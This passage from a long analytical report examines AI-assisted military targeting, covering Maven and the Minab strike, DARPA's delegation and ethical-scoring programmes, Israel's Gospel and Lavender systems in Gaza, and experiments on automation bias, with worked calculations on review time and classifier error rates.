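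A mistake from 1999 supports those who blame people. The CIA used outdated maps and told the military that a building in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had checked the site. That error happened without AI, and a slower campaign against Iran could also have targeted the school. The more limited case against Maven is that it helped a hurried staff prepare a very large number of targets, and that some of them trusted it to do a check that it did not do.

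Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack and said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its findings are not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

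Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument applies whether a person or a machine produced the label, since it is usually feasible to check a recent satellite image of a fixed building.

### Whether faster targeting leaves more time for judgment

Cukor says that before Maven, analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software collects the data, analysts could spend much longer judging each target. The objection is that commanders will use the saved time to attack more targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, told the Washington Post that as pressure to find targets grows, there must be checks that catch mistakes.

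A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose 20 analysts each work ten hours a day, which gives them 12,000 minutes between them. If they handle *N* targets a day and need *g* minutes to gather the data for each, the time left to review a target is

review time = 12,000/*N* − *g*

Suppose that without the software they handle 60 targets a day. They spend 200 minutes on each target, 194 on gathering data and six on review, in line with Cukor's percentages. Suppose also that the software cuts data gathering to 14 minutes.

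| Targets per day | Minutes gathering data, per target | Minutes left for review, per target |
|---|---|---|
| 60, without the software | 194 | 6 |
| 60, with the software | 14 | 186 |
| 300 | 14 | 26 |
| 600 | 14 | 6 |
| 800 | 14 | 1 |

If the commander keeps to 60 targets a day, the analysts have 31 times as long to review each one. At 300 they still have more than four times as long as before. At 600 the review time is back to its original level, and beyond that each target gets less scrutiny than it did without the software. Faster software only raises this threshold. If gathering took four minutes, for example, review time would fall back to six minutes at 1,200 targets a day.

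The table cannot show how long reviewers had to check targets for the Iran war, because the number of reviewers is not public and the calculation leaves out the extra analysts the military brought in. The available evidence suggests that speed did not lead to more careful judgment before the first day. Officials say that the order for a massive attack shortened the schedule, and three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked.

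More targets also mean more mistakes, even if each one gets the same review. If one approved target in 1,000 is wrong, a force that attacks 60 targets a day attacks a wrong one about every 17 days, and at 600 a day it does so about every 40 hours. Defenders of speed can answer that if the target list is fixed, the same number of mistakes simply happens sooner. A quick campaign may also leave the enemy less able to strike back, which could save lives. In this case, however, planners added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the attack, and the war lasted for months.

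Extra review time helps only if reviewers use it to look at new information. An officer who spent three hours on the old Minab file would still have read that the site was a naval base. According to Semafor, the human reviewers had little reason for doubt unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones.

Software could make that comparison for every target on a list, which is the best argument for using more of it. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these checks had already caught some anomalies. But if CNN's sources are right, the target database had automatic warnings about old intelligence before the war, and officers bypassed them because they were in a hurry.

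## From 2022: DARPA's tests of when people will hand over a decision

If officials' account of the Minab strike is right, some staff at Central Command left the checking of old intelligence to Maven without ever deciding to. DARPA's In the Moment program, announced in March 2022, studies deliberate delegation and tests whether people hand over a decision more readily to an AI that shares their priorities.

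*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) treats delegation as a decision about how to decide. A hiker at a fork in a trail has to choose a path, but may already have chosen whose advice to follow. Choosing an adviser in advance saves effort because it leaves less to consider at the fork.

DARPA began with battlefield triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first. Matt Turek, then the program's manager, wanted to test algorithms on decisions where trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. Developers normally test software against right answers, so he borrowed a method from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ, and an algorithm passes if its edge falls within the range of edges they draw. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) proposed comparing an algorithm's triage decisions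 with those of trusted medics in the same way.

### Matching a machine to a medic

The researchers first give a medic invented cases and use the answers to measure four attributes:

- Merit focus: how far the medic favors patients who were not to blame for what happened.
- Affiliation focus: how far the medic favors patients from the medic's own unit.
- Personal safety: how far the medic puts their own safety first when there is danger.
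- Search or stay: how far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

They then set up a language model to match a medic's profile. Kitware, the contractor that built one of the systems, explains in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, rather than choosing a patient itself. A simple calculation then picks the option closest to the medic's profile.

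Suppose a driver from the medic's own unit has caused a crash by speeding, and a stranger from another unit is as seriously injured as the driver. Medic A scores 0.7 on merit and 0.4 on affiliation, and medic B scores 0.2 and 0.8. In this invented case, the distance is the sum of the differences between the option's ratings and the medic's scores.

| Option | Merit rating | Affiliation rating | Distance from medic A | Distance from medic B |
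|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the driver first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Treat the stranger first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The software treats the stranger first when set to match A, and the driver first when set to match B. It is "aligned" in the program's sense either way.

*ALIGN* (2025) describes a similar test with a thief and a person who had tried to stop him. When researchers set the model to weigh "moral desert" heavily, it chose to treat the person who had intervened, on the grounds that this person had more "moral merit". The moral desert setting comes from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which took its attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts.

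### What the medics chose

The main results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Participants rated their trust in a model set close to their own priorities, a model set far from those priorities, and a baseline with no such setting. They also had to choose whether to delegate decisions to the aligned system or the baseline.

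The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the researchers matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several. Squaring these correlations shows that alignment accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Yet participants chose the aligned system over the baseline in 85 percent of the forced choices.

These results are compatible because a forced choice records which system a person prefers but not how strongly. A medic who barely trusts either system still has to pick one. Some people also give higher ratings than others, so a generous medic may rate the baseline higher than a skeptical medic rates the aligned system. That weakens the correlation across the group but does not affect each medic's choice between the two.

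The 85 percent figure is good evidence that shared priorities help a medic choose between two machines. But the medics could not answer that they would rather decide themselves, so the figure doesn't show how many would hand a casualty over to either machine. DARPA's original plan included a human professional as a third possible delegate, but McVay and colleagues report no comparison with one.

They checked whether the measured attributes predict people's actions, not only their choices on a questionnaire. In a virtual-reality emergency, the attributes predicted participants' behavior, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. The evaluation was not fully independent, because two Kitware researchers helped carry it out.

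A pilot study of 263 civilians with no medical training found a similar link between agreement and trust. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, showed participants a decision-maker whose choice was either the same as or the opposite of the one they had made in a similar case. Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87 percent. The correlations were again small, at 0.15 for participants from Reddit and 0.22 for those from an online work platform.

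Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations help most when the person already agrees with the machine, but their own estimates do not support this. Showing an explanation instead of none made more difference to people who disagreed with the machine, though the estimates are too uncertain to establish a pattern either way. This matters because an explanation is most useful when it lets someone judge a decision they would not have made themselves.

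In October 2025 British military medics took part in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton. Researchers measured how much weight the medics gave to a patient's merit and affiliation, as in the American tests, and to how long and how well the patient might live. They did this on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. The medics then reviewed decisions attributed to a lead medic and said whether they would delegate to that person, before learning that an AI had made the decisions.

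Hiding the AI keeps people's feelings about machines from affecting the result, which makes it easier to tell whether shared priorities matter. But the result is weak evidence of whether medics would knowingly delegate to software. Smith and colleagues cite one experiment in which people preferred humans for life-and-death decisions and another in which people preferred to delegate to AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the British defence laboratory Dstl in March 2026, gives no results.

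### Whether a trusted delegate makes good decisions

DARPA's *When should machines decide* describes the agency's goal as AI that people are "willing to trust" and would not be foolish to trust. The In the Moment program has measured only willingness, as DARPA's dogfight program did with its test pilots. Willingness doesn't show that the trust is justified, because a medic who agrees with a machine may be making the same mistake.

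A medic whose affiliation focus leads him to favor his own unit will tend to trust a system that does the same. But under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. If the stranger is bleeding faster than the driver, the stranger should be treated first, and a system that matches medic B too closely could get this wrong.

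The program replies that it studies cases without a single right answer. The questions about affiliation in the British trials, for instance, involved comparable injuries, so medical need could not determine who should be treated first. This is a fair defense of the experiment, but some answers can still be worse than others. A medic facing two equal injuries could toss a coin, which would at least favor nobody.

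The comparison with radiology is also weaker than it looks. An organ has a real edge even when experts disagree about where it is, and a surgeon may later find out which expert was closest, but no later discovery will show how much weight a medic should have given to his own unit. If most of the experts favor their own side, a machine whose decisions fall within their range probably will too.

Measuring these priorities could still do some good, because nobody usually records a medic's favoritism. An army that measured it could forbid it and set the software's affiliation score to zero. But the software would then follow the army's policy instead of each medic's priorities, and according to the program's findings, some medics would trust it less.

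A machine can share a person's priorities and still be incompetent. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) focuses on human characteristics such as risk tolerance, rather than the error rates that AI researchers usually associate with trust. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person would weigh shared values against the machine's accuracy and the range of actions open to it. An AI that ranks patients exactly as a medic would is still a bad delegate if it overlooks internal bleeding. A separate DARPA competition, the Triage Challenge, tests whether drones and robots can find casualties and assess their injuries. Its final was due in November 2026, according to *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in…* (Tucker, 2026).

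### From triage to decisions nobody supervises

In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek expected the research to support both fully automated decisions and partly automated ones that a person could override. The second phase began in April 2025. Kitware describes its aim as "human-off-the-loop delegation", meaning the machine decides without a person overseeing it.

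DARPA had planned to spend that phase on mass casualties, but the phase also included cyber defence. Cyber defenders have to weigh keeping information secret, accurate and available. Disconnecting a server, for example, may stop an intruder from stealing files, but it also stops everyone else from using them. The case for removing the person is stronger in cyber defence than in triage, because an attack can spread in seconds. McVay and colleagues list cyber defence as future research and give no results for it. DARPA's *In the Moment* now describes the program as aligning "super intelligence", although the systems in the triage tests ran on language models such as Mistral and DeepSeek.

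The same method could in principle apply to a strike. An officer who puts little weight on the family in the barn would presumably prefer software that does the same, and feel more confident approving the attack. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way to weigh the protection of one's own forces against proportionality, and suggests that an autonomous system could use it to decide whether to fire. A commander would need to know whether the system's weights were lawful as well as whether they matched the commander's own.

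### How ASIMOV would score a weapon

DARPA's ASIMOV program tests autonomous systems rather than people's willingness to trust them. The name stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values and refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The program is meant to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. It would score the software before anyone used it in war, unlike Arkin's ethical governor, which was supposed to block an unlawful attack as it happened.

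DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) sets out the planned method:

1. Take the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which are that it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Break each one down into things that a test can observe, such as whether the system can disengage.
2. Generate many simulated missions and make them progressively harder, for instance by moving civilians closer, changing the rules of engagement or having the enemy use deception.
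3. Run the weapon's software and record its final decision and the steps that led to it. Developers would have to provide "test ports" that expose those steps.
4. Turn the results into readiness levels, like the scale that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature a technology is.

DARPA planned two 12-month phases. It chose autonomous weapons as the hardest case and said it would not build any. It also set targets for the tests. By the end of the second phase, a test should be able to score 95 percent of the situations it is meant to cover, and similar situations should get the same score 95 percent of the time.

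These targets would catch an erratic test, but not one that is consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too low. To find out whether a high score means lawful behavior, researchers would need an independent judgment of what the weapon should have done. DARPA planned for an advisory group on ethics and law to review the results, but experts may disagree about the cases that are hardest to score.

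In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, awarded to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the research center of the weapons maker RTX, the American branch of Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. In ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025), a researcher on the university's team said that international debate had stayed "at a level of generality" and that the project would evaluate particular systems. The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

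### A drone that found its target and ignored bystanders

In May 2026, a team that included Kitware published one such test in the paper *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). They credit DARPA's funding without naming ASIMOV, but they use the same five principles and readiness levels. They broke the principles down into 135 observable items and tested software for a simulated drone that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks it as a target.

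Across 215 simulated setups, the drone was good at recognizing objects and usually completed its mission, so it would have passed a test that measured only whether it found the radar. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even in the easier scenarios. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

Their measure of "ethical difficulty" is less convincing. In their main worked example, it depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day, which make a vehicle harder to see but do not make it harder to decide whether to attack. DARPA had asked for a measure of how weapons reason about ethical problems, separate from how well they detect objects. The experiment came closer to that by varying how many civilians were present and how near they were.

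The scoring can also reward failure. A system's score on a run is the difficulty of the easiest item it passed, and the calculation leaves out any item it failed. A separate "confidence" figure gives the share of items passed. Diller and colleagues work through an example with three items:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Item with difficulty 30 | Passed | Failed |
| Item with difficulty 50 | Passed | Passed |
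| Item with difficulty 80 | Passed | Passed |
| Score | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | 67% |

The system did worse on the second run but got a higher score. If the easiest item had been "do not mark a target beside civilians", breaking that rule would have raised the score from 30 to 50. The researchers chose this method to keep difficulty separate from success. Anyone who reads both figures can see the failure, but a manufacturer might print only the score in its brochure.

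### Whether a score would license use

Critics worry that a number will make autonomous weapons easier to approve. DARPA's solicitation gives them some support, since it compares ASIMOV with the standards that came before the spread of Bluetooth and mobile phones, and calls such standards critical to "wider acceptance" of autonomy. A philosopher whose team had failed to win a contract told The New Republic that paying Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of AI weapons was like a satirical headline, because Raytheon would be making the weapons. Asked whether contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, Peter Asaro said "they do anyway".

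Asaro also told The New Republic that ethics is not quantitative, because people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. That is a good reason to doubt that a score measures a machine's character, but testers can still count how often a drone marks targets beside civilians. Rebecca Crootof, who was a visiting scholar at DARPA, defended the program, saying it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

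The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs, that people should ask whether their present course is likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of how to make instruments of violence comply with the law. Even an accurate score could not answer that question, because a weapon that passed every test might still lead a government to fight a war it would otherwise have avoided.

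The drone's poor result is evidence that not every weapon will pass these tests. It is less clear whether a low score would stop anyone from using a weapon, because ASIMOV does not aim to create a formal standard. A commander would not have to leave behind a weapon that scored badly, and companies could use good scores to help sell their weapons. DARPA has promised to make the tools public, which would help outsiders run the tests themselves. They would also need access to the weapon's software, which its manufacturer may want to keep secret.

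Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, have worked on software that scores the commander. According to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the user decides how to employ autonomous weapons alongside human teams, then receives an ethical score and coaching. The exercises teach what a weapon can and cannot do, which might lead a commander to ask how a drone behaves near civilians before sending it out. However, a good score in a philosophy class is weak evidence of how the same person would decide whether to approve a strike in four minutes.

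## From 2023: machine-made target lists in Gaza

The Israeli military was using software to help find targets in its war in Gaza while DARPA was studying delegation with invented patients and simulated drones. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. By mid-December, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Gaza's health officials counted 45,000 dead by December 2024, more than half of them women and children. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes their data.

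The two programs that have drawn the most attention are Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other physical targets, and Lavender, which scores people as suspected fighters. Ynet's *The first AI war* cites foreign reports that Israel also used both in the 2026 war with Iran.

Most of what the public knows about these target lists comes from three accounts that disagree. In April 2024 the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *Lavender* (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that +972 also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian. The Washington Post's investigation, published in December 2024 and reprinted by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and more than a dozen people. Most of these sources are anonymous, partly because describing military technology without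 permission is a crime in Israel. The third account is a denial by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026.

### How Gospel finds buildings

In earlier wars the Israeli military had run short of targets. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* describes how the military set up a directorate of several hundred soldiers and analysts to build a target "bank" before the next war. The work was slow. The Post's sources say analysts needed at least two independent sources for each target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it before it entered the bank.

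Gospel was meant to speed this up. Intercepted messages, satellite pictures, drone footage and social media posts go into a shared store called "the pool". Hundreds of algorithms search the pool for particular patterns. One looked through thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. Gospel combines the algorithms' estimates and proposes coordinates. An analyst vets them, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the bank.

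Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that before Gospel, analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

An internal audit found that some programs for processing Arabic misunderstood slang. Former officials told the Post that the reports reaching senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander who knew that one of the programs was weak could not tell which targets to doubt. Analysts could click through to the underlying data.

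### How Lavender scores people

Lavender learns from data about people Israeli intelligence has already identified as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It searches the rest of the population for the same features and, according to +972's sources, gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The Post's sources say that a person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

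Civilians can resemble fighters for innocent reasons. The officers told +972 and Local Call that Lavender had flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's old phone.

Some of these errors may have started with the training data. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said they had included in that data employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Software trained on such examples can learn the pattern perfectly and still pick out civilians. A test that used the same labels would count those selections as correct.

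People then choose a threshold score above which a person becomes a potential target. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak. Neither investigation establishes how many of them the air force attacked.

A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. The officers said the army preferred to bomb suspects at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. One officer had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

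### How much people checked

The accounts differ most on what happened between the score and the bomb.

| | +972 and Local Call | Washington Post | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people and produces lists of targets | A program that gives each person a percentage score | A "database" that links existing intelligence and does not list people eligible for attack |
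| Human review | About 20 seconds in one officer's case, to confirm that the target was male | Three minutes to five hours, but at times only a check that the target was male | An analyst independently examines the evidence and an authorized officer approves it |
| Civilians killed with a junior fighter | A fixed allowance of up to 15 or 20 | About 15, according to soldiers' testimony to the group Breaking the Silence | A separate assessment for each strike |

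The IDF's description of Lavender as a database is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of its data science center gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He described a system that compares people with known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The lecture supports the claim that the IDF's software ranked people, though the IDF may be right that nobody was allowed to attack a person merely for being in the database.

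The IDF's statement on human review mainly describes what its regulations require. This is weak evidence of what officers did in the first weeks of the war, when, according to one of them, superiors shouted at them for more targets. The Post's sources say that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from people to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. They also say that poorly trained soldiers in one division sometimes attacked without confirming the prediction.

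The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work. Kahn and colleagues say that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect", citing the Post. The Post's range suggests that 20 seconds was not the norm everywhere. But the Post also found that checks sometimes covered only the target's sex, and listening for a male voice takes only a few seconds. The evidence suggests that review varied widely and was sometimes almost absent.

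The same officer said the most common mistake arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking the target's sex cannot reveal that mistake, or show that a man with a high score is a police officer.

Software also helped estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. One soldier told the Post that his unit used a simple formula for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza:

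occupancy = people now in the district / people who normally live there

The unit counted people by the phones connected to a nearby cell tower. If occupancy was 25 percent or less, the display turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. In a district where 10,000 people normally live, 2,000 connected phones would give a figure of 20 percent and a green display. But if half the people still there were children without phones or adults with dead batteries, the true figure would be 40 percent. Even an accurate figure for the district would not show whether a family was inside a particular building.

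Outsiders cannot determine how common these practices were. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza, including Gospel and Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But it acknowledged in its press release, *Gaza*, that it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or to what extent the military combined them with other intelligence.

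### What a 10 percent error rate means

According to +972's sources, the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. So about one name in ten on the list was wrong, which does not mean that the software wrongly flagged one in ten civilians.

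An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 2 percent, or 20,000, are fighters. It finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else:

20,000 × 0.90 = 18,000 correct names

980,000 × 0.05 = 49,000 wrong names

The classifier mislabels 5 percent of civilians as fighters, but because civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, 73 percent of the names on its list are civilians. The same problem made Patriot's missile labels unreliable in 2003.

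If half of the wrong names belong to women and girls, checking each target's sex would remove those 24,500 names. The list would still contain 24,500 civilian men and boys and 18,000 fighters.

If the reported figures are right, Lavender must have been far more selective than this classifier. In a population of 2.3 million, it would have wrongly flagged about one civilian in 600. That is an impressive rate for a classifier, but it would still have put 3,700 people, or ten percent of the 37,000 names, on a list of targets by mistake.

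The figure of 3,700 is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent. The staff also checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is a looser test than the legal one. Hamas governed Gaza, so a ministry clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter.

The check also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. The same invented population shows what can happen when someone moves it:

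| Threshold | Fighters found | Civilians wrongly flagged | Correct names | Wrong names | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 40% | 0.1% | 8,000 | 980 | 11% |
| High | 70% | 1% | 14,000 | 9,800 | 41% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
| Low | 97% | 10% | 19,400 | 98,000 | 83% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 1,400 fighters and 49,000 civilians, or 35 civilians for each fighter. The people added are much less likely to be fighters than those already on the list, because the list already includes the most obvious fighters. An officer who knows that a sample was 90 percent accurate therefore knows very little about the names added when someone lowers the threshold.

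A senior officer told +972 that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the machine sometimes began to list civil defence workers and police as targets.

### Who sets the threshold

Someone has to choose how many civilians it is acceptable to list to find one more fighter, because no calculation can determine that number. The same is true of the limits on civilian harm in Arkin's ethical governor. If the officers' accounts are accurate, the Israeli army set such limits in a real war.

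Kahn and colleagues argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. In their view, the software only carried out a risk policy that people had already chosen.

Much of the evidence supports them. According to +972, the army first decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank, and turned to automation because it could not investigate so many people by hand. People also set and changed the allowance for civilian deaths. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. One of +972's sources said that in the first weeks of the 2023 war the allowance for a junior fighter fell from 15 to five and then rose again.

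But the software made the policy practical. When the list held only a few dozen senior commanders, adding a name meant finding evidence about that person. Once the software had scored everyone, an officer could add thousands of names by lowering the score threshold, without anyone examining them individually. A commander who would have hesitated to approve one man as a target on weak evidence might accept a 10 percent error rate across a list, because the rate doesn't identify the people listed by mistake.

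The senior officer defended the system much as Arkin had argued for robots that feel no anger. He trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Lavender felt no grief when it scored people, but the people who set its threshold did, and another officer thought the rules on civilian deaths contained an element of revenge.

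The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* agrees that in theory machine learning could help analysts make much more accurate decisions. An army could use a score to decide which people to investigate first, then investigate them properly. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the target center around the clock. If each had spent 12 hours a day only on Lavender's names, they could have given all 37,000 the full five hours of review in about 51 days. It would have taken longer because they had other work, but an army willing to attack more slowly could have reviewed the names carefully.

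### Permission to attack and the shortage of targets

Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa, who study the law of war, argue that even a perfectly accurate target list could make a war more destructive. They note that the law permits an army to attack enemy fighters but does not generally require it to attack every fighter it finds.

Shany and Shereshevsky first applied the point to autonomous weapons in *Programmed to Obey* (2025), which objects to such weapons even if they follow the law better than people do. In a shorter essay published the same year, they describe the law as a "ceiling" on the harm an army may do and the harm it actually does as a "floor". The gap exists because people hold back. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had a naked enemy in their sights, could lawfully have shot him,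 and chose not to. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would close the gap.

They wrote that this objection generally does not apply to decision-support software, because a person can still decline to attack. Their later argument concerns the number of targets. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that armies have held back for moral and practical reasons, and because they did not know of enough targets. In his example, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year, more than 180 times as many. If the commander approves the same share as before, destruction rises by the same factor, and every strike may still be lawful.

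The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, and ignorance is an unreliable restraint, because an army that lacks good targets may attack bad ones. One of +972's sources said that early in the war the army knocked down four buildings when it knew the target was in one of them. Better information might have saved the other three. Supporters of the software also argue that finding targets faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties, although the war in Gaza had lasted 14 months when one of them told the Post this.

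Another of +972's sources said that the mass bombing of junior fighters stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs in case of war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. This fits badly with the claim that the army approved Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, so at least one of the dates is probably wrong. If the source is right about the reason, the supply of weapons limited the bombing once the supply of names no longer did.

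### A stricter rule on civilian harm

Shany and Shereshevsky suggest compensating for the lost restraint with a stricter rule of proportionality. The present rule gives commanders wide discretion to decide how much civilian harm is excessive. One version of their proposal would presume a strike illegal if it relied on decision-support software and the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number. Another would allow armies to use such software only to attack high-value targets.

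Shereshevsky points out two difficulties. States would have to agree on what a high-value target is, and a fixed limit could encourage the defending side to hide more of its fighters among civilians, whose presence would make an attack illegal.

If the rule set a fixed limit of, say, five civilians, officers might also treat a strike expected to kill four as already approved, which is close to how +972's sources say the army used its own fixed numbers. Applying the rule would also require knowing which strikes had relied on software, and Israel's senior commanders could not have known that if the Post's account is right.

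The fixed limit per strike also does little about volume, the problem it is meant to solve. An army that attacks 100 targets a year and kills five civilians each time kills 500 civilians a year, while one that attacks 50 targets a day and kills one civilian each time kills 18,250, even though every strike stays well under the limit. Restricting the software to high-value targets would work better because it would shorten the list. Under such a rule, the army could not have used Lavender to find junior fighters.

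### Whether the software made the war more destructive

Shereshevsky leaves open whether a war as bitter as the one in Gaza would have been less destructive without this software. The best evidence that it would have been comes from two people who told the Post that the army's target bank ran low early in the war and that Gospel refilled it, so the bombing could continue without a break.

Kochavi's figure suggests that Gospel played a more limited role. At 100 targets a day, it would have produced about 6,800 between 7 October and mid-December, less than a third of the 22,000 that Israel struck. The rest must have come from the existing target bank, from other methods, or from Gospel working faster than he had said. The IDF announced on 2 November that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, but that help could have ranged from finding a building to updating its coordinates.

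Armies have also destroyed cities without software to suggest targets. +972 Magazine compares the scale of the damage in Gaza with that of the Blitz on London. Without Gospel, the Israeli army might have slowed its bombing when it ran short of targets, or it might have kept bombing with less information about what it was hitting. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the army's leaders had already chosen to accept far more civilian deaths than before.

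Researchers could narrow the question by finding out which of the 22,000 targets came from software and whether analysts would have found those targets without it. They could not learn this from the reports that commanders received.

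## 2022 to 2026: experiments on how machine advice changes a decision to strike

Experimenters can test how machine advice changes a decision to strike by showing similar people the same case with different advice and comparing their choices. Nobody can make that comparison for the officers in Gaza or at US Central Command, who decided each case only once, with their software. The experimental results so far conflict. Members of the public often gave in to a machine's wrong advice, while soldiers in two studies discounted or ignored a machine's advice.

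The public's behavior looks like automation bias, and the soldiers' looks like algorithm aversion. Whether either label fits depends on how good the advice was and how well people could judge without it.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults to identify aircraft. The survey ran in 2022 in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell their own country's planes from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures, with feedback, and then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more. The last five were harder because one of these features was hidden.

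After most answers, participants received advice from a "team member", either a human analyst or an algorithm. The researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Its advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the rate depended on how much people knew about AI and how often they had used it. People with the least background switched 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among those with a little more and fell to 16 percent at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. The fall is less certain than the rise because few participants scored near the top, and only 25 answered both factual questions about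 AI fully correctly.

People were also more willing to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and most willing when that adviser was human. When the adviser was described as still in training, they switched more often for an algorithm than for a human, perhaps because they expected a half-trained person to make more mistakes than a half-trained machine.

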